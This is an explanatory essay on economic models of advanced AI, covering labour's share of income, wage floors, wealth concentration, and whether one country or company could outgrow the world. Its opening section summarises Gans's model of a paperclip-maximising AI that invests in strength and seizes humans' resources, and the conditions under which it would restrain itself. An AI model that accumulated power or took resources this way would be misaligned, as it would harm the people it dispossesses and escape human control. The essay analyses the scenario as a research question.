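Most of these contests have a fixed prize. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* contrasts them with models in which people fight over what they produce. In those models, a new participant adds to the total instead of only competing for a share of it. But when people can take what others produce, growth also gives them more to take.

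*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that can invest in the power to take resources. Gans borrows the idea of a "jungle" economy from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which anyone can seize everything a weaker person owns without using up any resources. The AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them.

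Gans then drops the assumption that the AI starts out strong. The AI must now spend resources to become stronger, and each increase in strength lets it take the resources of slightly stronger people. If each step gains more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than everyone. It must also fund each step from what it has already taken, so it starts with the weakest people and works its way up.

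Growth can make this worse. If everyone's resources grew tenfold while the cost of strength stayed the same, each step would be more profitable, and an AI that would once have stopped halfway might continue to the end. If the cost of strength also grew tenfold, the AI would face the same choice as before. So how much people can spend on defending themselves matters as much as how rich they are.

Gans nevertheless concludes that the paperclip AI may restrain itself. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources and make no paperclips. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on, for the same reason that people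 should hesitate to switch on a powerful AI they can't control. It would still use research AIs, which can't take anything from it, and would get its resources by voluntary trade. Gans says that, on these assumptions, the paperclip AI's existence can't make people worse off.

Gans doubts that the AI could simply design the specialist to hand over whatever it seized, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and might keep accumulating power just in case. He is less confident about an AI that can make itself stronger while keeping its original goals. Such an AI wouldn't need a separate specialist, so the reason for restraint would disappear. He says his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible, and he doesn't intend the result as a call for complacency.

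The restraint also depends on the control problem remaining unsolved. Governments or companies with an AI that reliably followed orders could tell it to accumulate power without fearing that it would turn on them, and under Gans's argument they would have no reason to hold back. On the other hand, the jungle model assumes there are no coalitions, so the weak can't combine against the strongest, although they often have in real conflicts.

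## Growth models within a society: who is paid when AI can do all work?

In Gans's jungle economy, the strong get rich by taking what the weak own. Income could also become very concentrated in a society where everyone obeys the law, if the people who own the machines earned most of it in the market. Restrepo's model shows how this could happen even as wages rise, with labour's share of income falling towards zero.

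### Restrepo's economy

Restrepo divides the work an economy does into kinds, such as growing food or diagnosing illnesses. A person can do each kind, or an AI system can do the same amount with some quantity of compute. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as making this quantity finite for every kind of work. An economy can therefore have AGI without having enough compute to use it for all work. For physical work, he also counts the energy that machines use. He even includes therapy, arguing that enough computation could make up for the missing human touch, though it might cost too much to be practical.

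Which work people still do as compute grows depends on whether it is *bottleneck* work or *supplementary* work. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work keeps increasing or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, advancing science and defending the country. The economy can keep growing without any more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or, he suggests, academic economics.

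In the long run, AI systems do some of every kind of bottleneck work, meaning work whose shortage would hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose that only people grew food and AI systems did everything else. As compute increased, everything except food would become more plentiful, and the price of food would rise until moving some compute into farming became profitable. People might keep doing hotel work, because a shortage of hotel staff doesn't hold back the rest of the economy.

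Before AGI, people and computers need each other. Afterwards, they can stand in for each other. If it would take five units of compute to replace a worker, then employing her is worth as much as having five more units. Long-run output is therefore a sum:

Y = A(Q + H) + N

Here Q is the stock of compute and A is the output each unit produces. H is the compute needed to replace all the workers who compete with AI. N is the contribution of people whose supplementary work nobody has automated. It is always less than the compute needed to replace them could produce, since otherwise automating some of their work would be profitable. When Q is very large, doubling it roughly doubles output.

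In a competitive market, a worker who competes with AI earns what her replacement compute would produce, and one who does only unautomated supplementary work earns less than that. If E is the compute it would take to replace everyone, this puts a ceiling on the labour share:

labour share ≤ E / (Q + E)

For example, suppose there are 100 workers, and one unit of compute can replace one worker and produce one unit of output. With 100 units of compute, output is 200 and the workers get half of it. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and they get 1%. Their total wages are 100 in both cases.

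Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI because some of the workers could always leave and produce things in the old way. If the economy is already efficient, their leaving can't raise total output, so they must already be contributing (and earning) at least as much as they would on their own. This argument applies to workers as a group, so some can still lose. For instance, a worker's pay may drop suddenly when AI systems learn the last task that only people with her skills could do.

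He extends the model to AI systems that also do scientific research. Better technology then makes both compute and people more productive. The equations imply that wages would keep rising as long as compute did, but labour's share of income would still tend to zero.

### How much compute it would take

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. If it took that much compute to replace a person, replacing eight billion people would take between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations per second. The ceiling on the labour share falls to 1% when the stock of compute is 99 times that, or roughly 8 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^29. To reach this range, the world's compute would have to grow from its 2023 level of 10^21 by a factor of between 8 million and 800 million.

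If compute tripled every year, as the stock of AI chips did in 2025, this would take about 14 to 19 years. If compute doubled every two years, this would take 46 to 59 years. Some of that growth has happened since 2023. The brain is only a rough guide, because an AI system might need much more or much less computation to do a person's job. However, the growth rate affects the date more than the exact amount of computation needed. If AI needed only a tenth as much computation as the brain, the date would come just two years sooner with annual tripling.

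In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that rapid growth will last. They note that the performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. If progress in chips and algorithms stalled, each doubling of compute would cost about twice as much as the last, and it might not pay to automate work that AI could do. They cite an estimate, from an analysis of computer vision, that employing people will remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

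This objection is mostly about timing, but Thompson and colleagues add that the economy could settle into a state where compute stops growing. The labour share would then stay above zero.

### When something else is fixed

Restrepo's production function contains only compute and labour. Thompson and colleagues object that minerals, space and energy may also limit growth, and that his results hold only if AI can replace these too. His function also assumes that people who become twice as rich want twice as much of everything. In fact, their spending shifts towards things like health care and education, and some of what they want is positional, like the house with the best view in town.

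How a fixed resource affects incomes depends on how easily compute can stand in for it. Let T be the amount of a fixed factor, such as land with a good power supply. T stays at 1 while compute, Q, grows from 1 to 100. If T is hard to replace, output might be

Y = 1 / (0.9/Q + 0.1/T)

and if it is easy to replace, output might be

Y = (0.9√Q + 0.1√T)²

Either way, output starts at 1. If markets are competitive, the owners of T start with 10% of income.

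| Compute | Output if T is hard to replace | Share going to T's owners | Output if T is easy to replace | Share going to T's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 82.8 | 1% |

In the hard case, output rises about ninefold and almost all of it goes to the owners of T. The income of compute owners rises from 0.9 to a peak of 2.5, when Q reaches 9. Every further unit makes them poorer as a group, and they end up with 0.76 despite having 100 times as much compute. They would therefore benefit from buying up T early. In the easy case, T's owners also get about nine times richer, but the rest of the economy grows so much faster that their share of income becomes very small.

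Both formulas have the form Y = (0.9Q^r + 0.1T^r)^(1/r), with r equal to −1 in the hard case and ½ in the easy one. The value of r determines how strongly people respond to prices. If T becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, users cut the amount of T per unit of compute by about 29% in the hard case and by 75% in the easy one. Their spending on T relative to compute therefore rises in the hard case and falls in the easy one. As r approaches zero, the changes in price and use cancel out, and T's owners keep 10% whatever happens. The formulas assume that this response never changes, although people have good reason to invent substitutes during a severe shortage.

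In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the interviewer starts from the idea that value will go to whatever is scarce. The table suggests that scarcity alone is not enough, because T is equally scarce in both cases but its owners get most of the income only when nothing else can replace it.

So far, growth has looked more like the easy case. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, much less than in the distant past and with few signs of recovering. This figure excludes urban land, which is valuable mainly because other people are nearby. They expect the share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The same resource could thus be easy to do without for decades and later become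 the main object of competition.

### Does scarce compute protect wages?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. His argument uses *comparative advantage*, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose that in an hour, some quantity of compute can produce either $1,000 worth of medical advice or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of advice. Using the compute for medicine would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the compute goes to engineering and the patient sees the human doctor.

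This explains why the doctor has a job, but her hour is still worth only $200. Restrepo's model adds a ceiling of $400, because a fifth of the compute could do as much for the patient as she does, and that fifth would earn $400 in engineering. If patients came to value her hour at more than $400, it would be more profitable to take that compute out of engineering and replace her with it.

Smith expects the ceiling on wages to keep rising. He argues that as AI makes society richer, people will pay more for its best uses, which makes compute too valuable to spend on ordinary jobs. But in Restrepo's model, the price of compute falls towards a fixed level as the stock grows, because extra compute can expand every bottleneck in proportion. A limited supply of compute then keeps wages above zero but doesn't make them grow. For wages to grow, technology would have to keep improving, or people would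 have to want more of what only other people can provide.

He also attaches a condition that many readers missed and that he stressed when he republished the essay in 2026. Comparative advantage protects wages only if the limit on AI is specific to AI, as a shortage of chips would be. Energy and land are different because people need them too. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but they also took up urban land and human effort that were worth more elsewhere, so their numbers collapsed. If the owners of AI could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this, and he favours some limit on how much land and energy data centres can use. He also doubts that energy is the only obstacle to making chips. The cost of a chip factory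 has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects the shared limits to eventually push wages down. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In the past, wages had a floor at subsistence, because if workers starved, there would be fewer of them and pay would recover. If AI systems can do the same work on less energy than a human body needs, that floor disappears. Comparative advantage doesn't restore it, since it guarantees that both sides gain from trade but not that workers earn enough to survive.

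Several other writers make similar points. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that we still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in such an unfamiliar economy. Tabarrok (2025), who had argued that AGI wouldn't make human labour worthless, notes in *What About The Horses?* that Barnett agrees with this literal claim, which still allows for wages too low to live on.

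So Smith and Barnett mostly agree about the mechanism and differ over which limit will bind. Barnett's equations suggest that the pace of change matters a great deal. In his version with land, output is A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where L is labour (human or artificial), K is capital, W is land, A is technology, and the exponents add up to 1. If L and K both grow by some factor while land and technology stay the same, wages are divided by that factor raised to the power *c*. With *c* at 0.05, in line with the 5% that natural resources earn, a millionfold expansion only halves wages. But if AI multiplies the labour supply a hundredfold before anyone can build more factories and railways, and *a* is 0.65, wages fall by 80%.

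Barnett's short-run worry is based on the second case. He thinks better technology could plausibly outweigh the effect for many years, and he expects the land problem to dominate only once innovation nears its physical limits. A wage collapse within 20 years therefore seems to require either that AI labour grows faster than everything it works with, or that land and energy are much harder to replace than he assumes in his equation.

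Barnett also says he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People with no useful wage could live well on dividends, government payments or charity. Whether they do depends on who owns the machines and what the owners have to share.

### Who owns the machines

A falling labour share moves income from work to ownership. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, the labour share could fall to zero and the only effect on income inequality would be to remove differences in pay. Concentrated ownership also has little effect on income inequality while it yields little income. Trammell and Patel mention that two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, which has almost no effect on national inequality.

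The two have to occur together. Imagine 100 people with equal wages, in an economy where 60% of income goes to labour. Suppose they own capital in the same proportions as Americans own public shares. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% then own 54% and the poorest half own 1%. The richest person gets about 22% of all income, and the poorest fifty get about 30% between them. If the labour share falls to zero and ownership of capital stays the same, the richest person gets 54% and the poorest fifty get 1%.

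Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing under full automation. The economist Thomas Piketty had claimed that the wealth gap tends to widen indefinitely because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to run them. As the rich added machines, each machine earned less and workers' pay rose, which corrected some of the inequality. Under full automation, new machines don't need workers, so this correction stops. They define full automation loosely enough that some people could still work and earn high wages.

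The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The US figure could rise above 0.75, because poorer Americans' wealth is largely in ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is over 0.9, and ownership of young private companies is more unequal still.

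*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, January 2026) separates two claims in the essay. The first is that labour's share will go to zero. The second is that, if it does, a global and progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Trammell qualified the second claim after a reader objected that taxing consumption could also equalise what people have left after tax. He replied that only redistributing capital would equalise wealth itself. Wealth matters more for the question of power, because a person who lives on a monthly payment has an income but controls none of the capital that produces it.

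Such a tax would be hard to collect. If one country raises its rate, investors can make all their new investments elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5% annual return, a low-tax country would take around a decade to hold twice as much of an investor's capital as an otherwise identical high-tax country. At a 100% return, this would take one year. Faster capital growth therefore gives a government less time to reach a tax agreement with its neighbours.

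A commenter on the essay thought that AI systems might end up owning nearly everything, because rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems would understand better than human investors do. This challenges the essay's prediction that future wealth will belong to today's rich and their heirs, but it gives everyone else no reason to expect a larger share.

All these models also take the rules as given. Thompson and colleagues point out that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers' pay might then no longer follow what they contribute. Workers could get less than the model predicts, or a government could give them more. (Whether workers would still have the political leverage to insist on this is a separate question.)

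### What simulations of such economies assume

Several models published in 2026 include ownership explicitly. In Bayraktar (2026), *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, households save, earn wages that depend on their skills, and own some of the profits from automation. Automation lowers consumption and capital in the model when ownership is concentrated, but raises both when ownership is broader.

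Ownership accounts for only part of the difference. In the bad scenario, automation also exposes low-skilled workers more, makes old equipment obsolete faster and makes it harder for people to move into skilled work. Bayraktar found that reversing the last of these assumptions alone raised consumption, output and capital substantially. He calls the bad scenario a stress test. A rough comparison with American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

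*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) presents a theory of when automation can finance itself. Workers' savings help to fund new machines, so automation that cuts wages too quickly could undermine its own funding. The economy reaches *breakaway* when the savings generated by machines and artificial labour are enough to keep automation going. It can move closer to this point even when further automation reduces total output, as long as enough income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. In the model, investors who anticipate breakaway may begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them.

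In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models 2,000 households as machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth rises only from around 0.6 to about 0.63. This looks much milder than Trammell and Patel's prediction, but the model includes two limits on inequality that they expect to disappear. Production still needs both machines and people, and in each period some households die and poorer ones replace them, which breaks up fortunes. The result also depends on how much investment returns differ between households. The richest 1% end up with about 12% of wealth if the spread in returns is 3 percentage points, and 39% if it is 7 points.

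An income tax that pays for a universal basic income barely changes the distribution of wealth, leaving the Gini coefficient for households at 0.58. A 2% annual wealth tax reduces it to 0.15. Wossnig warns that this exaggerates what a real tax could do, because households in the model hand over shares to the state at book value and the share price doesn't change. Households become more equal to one another, but the state gradually acquires most of the economy's capital through its surpluses. The household Gini coefficient doesn't include the state's holdings, and whether power has become more concentrated depends on who controls the state.

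Wossnig's results also change when the AI's owners live abroad. If they charge licence fees worth about an eighth of the country's output, as he assumes, they gradually come to own about 70% of its capital, and a wealth tax on residents doesn't apply to them. If the fees grow as automation spreads, they end up owning almost all of the capital.

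## Growth models between rivals: could one country or company outgrow the rest?

In Wossnig's simulation, the foreign owners of AI gradually buy up another country's capital with the fees they charge. A country that led in AI might not need to buy anything. If its own economy grew fast enough, every other economy could become tiny by comparison, even while keeping all its capital. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether this could be a peaceful route to what Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for complete world domination. Davidson says his conclusions are tentative.

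### Why the larger economy could pull away

In recent history, countries' output has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. If two economies grow at the same rate, their shares of the total don't change.

Davidson thinks AGI could make growth *superexponential*, which means that the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Today a country can invest its output in machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, it could build them, and they would produce more output to invest in still more workers. He illustrates this with the formula

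Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, that k is 1/6000, and that they neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
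|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1% a year |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 2% a year |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10% a year |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 100% a year |

The follower almost triples its output, but its share falls from 40% to 2%. It takes 50 years to reach the leader's starting output of 60, and in year 99 it is still 50 years behind. Its share falls because an economy can grow far more in 50 years once growth has sped up, so the same lag in time becomes a much larger gap in output.

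The formula can't hold forever, because it gives the leader infinite output in year 100. The result also depends on extraordinary growth rates. After 50 years, when the leader is growing at 2% a year, its share has risen by only seven percentage points.

### How fast growth would have to be

A more realistic assumption is that growth speeds up and then levels off. Davidson calculates that at today's rate of about 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same path and growth eventually settles at a constant rate, the leader's final share depends on how much an economy grows in 14 years at that rate.

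| Rate at which growth settles | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 60% |
| 5% a year | 66% |
| 18% a year | 91% |
| 41% a year (doubling every two years) | 99% |

Economists disagree about which row is realistic, or whether AI will speed up growth much at all. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with people who think world output could grow more than 30% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios up to 2030, and in the most modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. The 5% row comes from forecasts cited in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). In a scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts expected growth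 of roughly 5% a year in 2050, and economists expected less. The same post uses 18% as the growth rate of a fully automated economy.

In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson explains why very fast growth isn't absurd. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He says this happened because people used to be an accumulable factor: more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at about 2% a year. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop.

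Extrapolating the old trend without accounting for what caused it is risky. The curve that best fits the history of world output reaches infinity by 2047. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, in 1960 three researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

Many growth models produce no acceleration. The standard models Davidson found in long-range forecasts take the growth of labour and technology as given, so more output can only add capital. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and this feedback is too weak to keep growth going. In *semi-endogenous* models, researchers produce new technology, but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. Growth should slow as the world's population levels off. Davidson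 thinks these models probably give the best account of the last century.

However, a model of the last century assumes that people have to do the work. When Davidson instead let capital replace labour very effectively, a wide range of standard models predicted explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate. So the main question is whether full automation will happen, or whether a few tasks that only people can do will hold everything else back. Growth could also become faster without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but leaves estimating it with feedback from the wider economy to future work.

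### Trade blocs, suppliers and later splits

The formula treats each country as self-sufficient. Countries that trade are closer to a single economy, so Davidson argues that the larger trading bloc should grow faster. Suppose one country has an output of 40 and three others have 20 each, with the same k as before. If nobody trades, the largest country has 98% of total output by year 149. If the three smaller countries trade freely with each other but not with the largest, they grow like a single economy with an output of 60, and the largest country has only 2% by year 99.

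A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs more than half of world output before it cuts the others off. The United States has about 25%. Davidson thinks its lead in AI could plausibly take it past half, and cites the precedent of Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be over 70%. The comparison is generous to Davidson's claim, since Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of world output elsewhere.

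A bloc could pass half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% between them, though they would lose that majority if Canada left.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chipmaking depends on specialised work in many countries and on machines from the Dutch company ASML that would be very hard to reproduce. Davidson replies that a leading country might accept the loss of output from cutting itself off. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate terms that kept it on course to outgrow the others.

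This reply assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 30, the others would be ahead. Recovery time also depends on when the break happens. In the worked example, a leader whose output fell to a third at the start would need 200 years to recover, but after the same fall in year 99 it would need two years. Davidson is right that the loss could be brief, but only for a country already growing extremely fast.

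A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent that endangered its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, but Davidson doubts that this fear would always stop them. A shared ideology might hold the members together, and if the bloc was a single country, its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. The second reason holds only if a government could still control its richest citizens when they owned most of the machines.

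### Can the others copy the leader?

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that a leading country has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for part of the twentieth century by adopting existing techniques. Similarly, the developers of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods.

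A leading country that wanted to keep rivals from copying its technology would have to stop its own companies from making sales that make the country richer. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both gain, but German engineers can also take the robot apart and learn how to build one. Neither company has a reason to care that this reduces America's share of future output, so the government would have to block the sale.

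The incentive to sell would be very strong. If American companies had abundant AI labour, they would need factories, raw materials and human workers to get the most out of it, and most of these are abroad. Davidson expects AI systems built in America to direct workers in German factories, which would make new machines on German soil. If several AI companies competed for these deals, the German firms might even keep most of the gains. (He leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy the factories.)

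He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He doesn't know whether any country would. It could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

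Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in the comments that Davidson had overestimated diffusion. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, its rivals might still need months to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. There would also be less to steal, since AI systems would do the research and no human employee would know the important secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a lead of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

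Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries developing AI, with diffusion closing a fixed fraction of the gap between them each month. Suppose a follower does no research of its own and closes 10% of the gap each month. It settles at about 91% of the leader's level if the leader improves by 1% a month, 50% if the leader improves by 10% a month, and 9% if the leader doubles every month. Kokotajlo in effect held the 10% constant while the leader sped up. If copying speeds up as much as invention does, the follower's relative position doesn't change.

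Kokotajlo had pictured rivals trying to copy the work of superhuman AI, while Davidson had pictured countries that had bought or built AI almost as good as the leader's. Davidson then conceded that a country using AI six months behind the frontier might well be too slow if progress was as fast as in *AI 2027*. He still thought it could catch up once AI software stopped improving rapidly, if building the new factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have most of the world's useful industry by then. The dispute is therefore about whether the leader's physical industry can overtake the rest of the world's before its lead in AI disappears.

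Even 90% of world output might not be enough for domination. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson deliberately left military questions out of his essay, but when a reader raised this one, he answered that such a large economic lead would probably bring technology that could eventually disable a rival's nuclear forces. This is possible, but the decisive step would then be disabling those forces rather than peaceful growth.

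### Resources that nobody owns yet

Davidson also argues that a country could take resources that nobody controls. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that could collect the rest in space would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Growth would then lead back to a contest over a fixed amount of energy, since there is only one sun nearby.

A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the new resources, so its share wouldn't rise. Under the ratio form of contest, it would get 90% only if each side's effort were raised to a power of more than 5, which would give the larger side a very strong advantage.

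But a country might not need to win a contest if it started early. Suppose that two countries build solar collectors that can make more collectors, and that each country's stock doubles every year. If one starts seven years before the other with the same number, it will always have 128 times as many, and will hold more than 99% of the space when they run out of room. Its rival would have to seize some of the collectors or stop them from spreading while there was still space left. Forethought leaves open whether the first country would have such an advantage. Other countries might see what was coming and intervene.

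Even if everyone takes resources in proportion to their output, the timing could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. As it approaches the limits of what technology can do, the others can catch up, and its share should fall. But if it claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, the others would have only 10% of the energy even after matching its technology.

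Current law doesn't clearly prevent this. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space by declaring sovereignty or occupying it. But a 2015 US law lets US citizens own the resources they extract there, and a few other countries have passed similar laws. A country that filled an orbit with solar collectors could say it was using the sun's energy without claiming the orbit. The treaty also has no enforcement body, and a country far ahead of all others might ignore it.

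### One company against the world

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else, including its own country, and produce more than half of world output. No company today earns even 1% of it.

The company would start by gaining a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, improve its software rapidly, and use the lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour.

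It would still need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. The company couldn't buy that much even if it spent $1 trillion a year, so it would need equipment that could build more of itself. A stock of $1 trillion that doubled nine times would be worth $512 trillion. If the company expected to keep its monopoly for nine months after acquiring the first trillion, its capital would have to double every month. (This leaves out any growth in everyone else's capital.)

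In the essay, Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that speed, nine months would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion. He later decided this was the wrong starting point, because the company might first go through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Much better AI could then design equipment that doubled faster. In the comments he suggested that the most plausible case would have a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time of a month that kept getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would have $16 trillion at the end, or 4% of what the rest of the world has. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

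A company has one advantage over a country in coordinating sales. It can refuse any deal that would help others catch up, whereas a government would have to restrain thousands of firms. But the company would depend on other firms that didn't want to be left behind. ASML, for example, could demand a large part of the profits for its help, or wait six months and work with the company's nearest rival. Foreign governments could tax factories on their territory, and the company's own government would have strong security reasons to intervene before a private firm controlled most of the world's industry.

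### Countries that start far behind

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, addresses a broader version of Davidson's question. It is named after the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The paper considers whether AI will cause a second divergence, but mostly covers what can be measured today.

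The paper collects estimates of how much AI will raise output, mostly over about ten years. They range from about 1% to 45%. If the highest estimate came true for the United States and no other country gained anything, America's share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%. All of these estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The paper leaves AGI out of its analysis, although it cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that output could grow by 45% *a year* if machines could do everything. If only the United States grew that fast, while everyone else grew at 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. So the paper's estimates don't contradict Davidson's argument, which depends on AGI.

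Its comparison of countries shows a wide gap in private investment but a much smaller one in the quality of the best models. American companies received $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though China's public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. Seven countries have a model among the top 200, and the last of them, Israel, is only 11 months behind the United States. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries for less than 1%. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the President's annual economic report, repeats the question about a second divergence but doesn't answer it. Both documents also promote American dominance in AI, so they are not neutral sources.

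Other data suggest that poor countries will adopt AI more slowly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that use of Anthropic's Claude models rises strongly with national income, and warns that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) compares 141 countries and finds that work in rich ones is much more exposed to AI. A country can also be exposed through its workers abroad. Jobs in Tajikistan are less exposed than average, but its workers in Russia, where jobs are highly exposed, send home money worth 37% of Tajikistan's output.

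Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimates the losses such a delay could cause. In its model, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Falling automation costs then speed up growth everywhere, but poorer countries feel the effect later (Latham-Proença, 2026, *Catch-up growth after AI*). A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Malawi who costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity, and rely more on physical work, which AI will probably automate later. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

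Coefficient Giving's central scenario assumes this ten-year delay. Automation takes 15 years in the leading economies, and growth under full automation is 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Cutting the delay by one year is worth $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of the world's annual output.

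Most of the gap comes from the assumed delay and growth rate, because ten years of growth at 18% instead of 2% makes an economy more than four times as large. If growth rose only to 5%, the same delay would leave a gap of about a third. The model also assumes that every poor country eventually automates as fully as the leaders. That may be too optimistic, since Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today.

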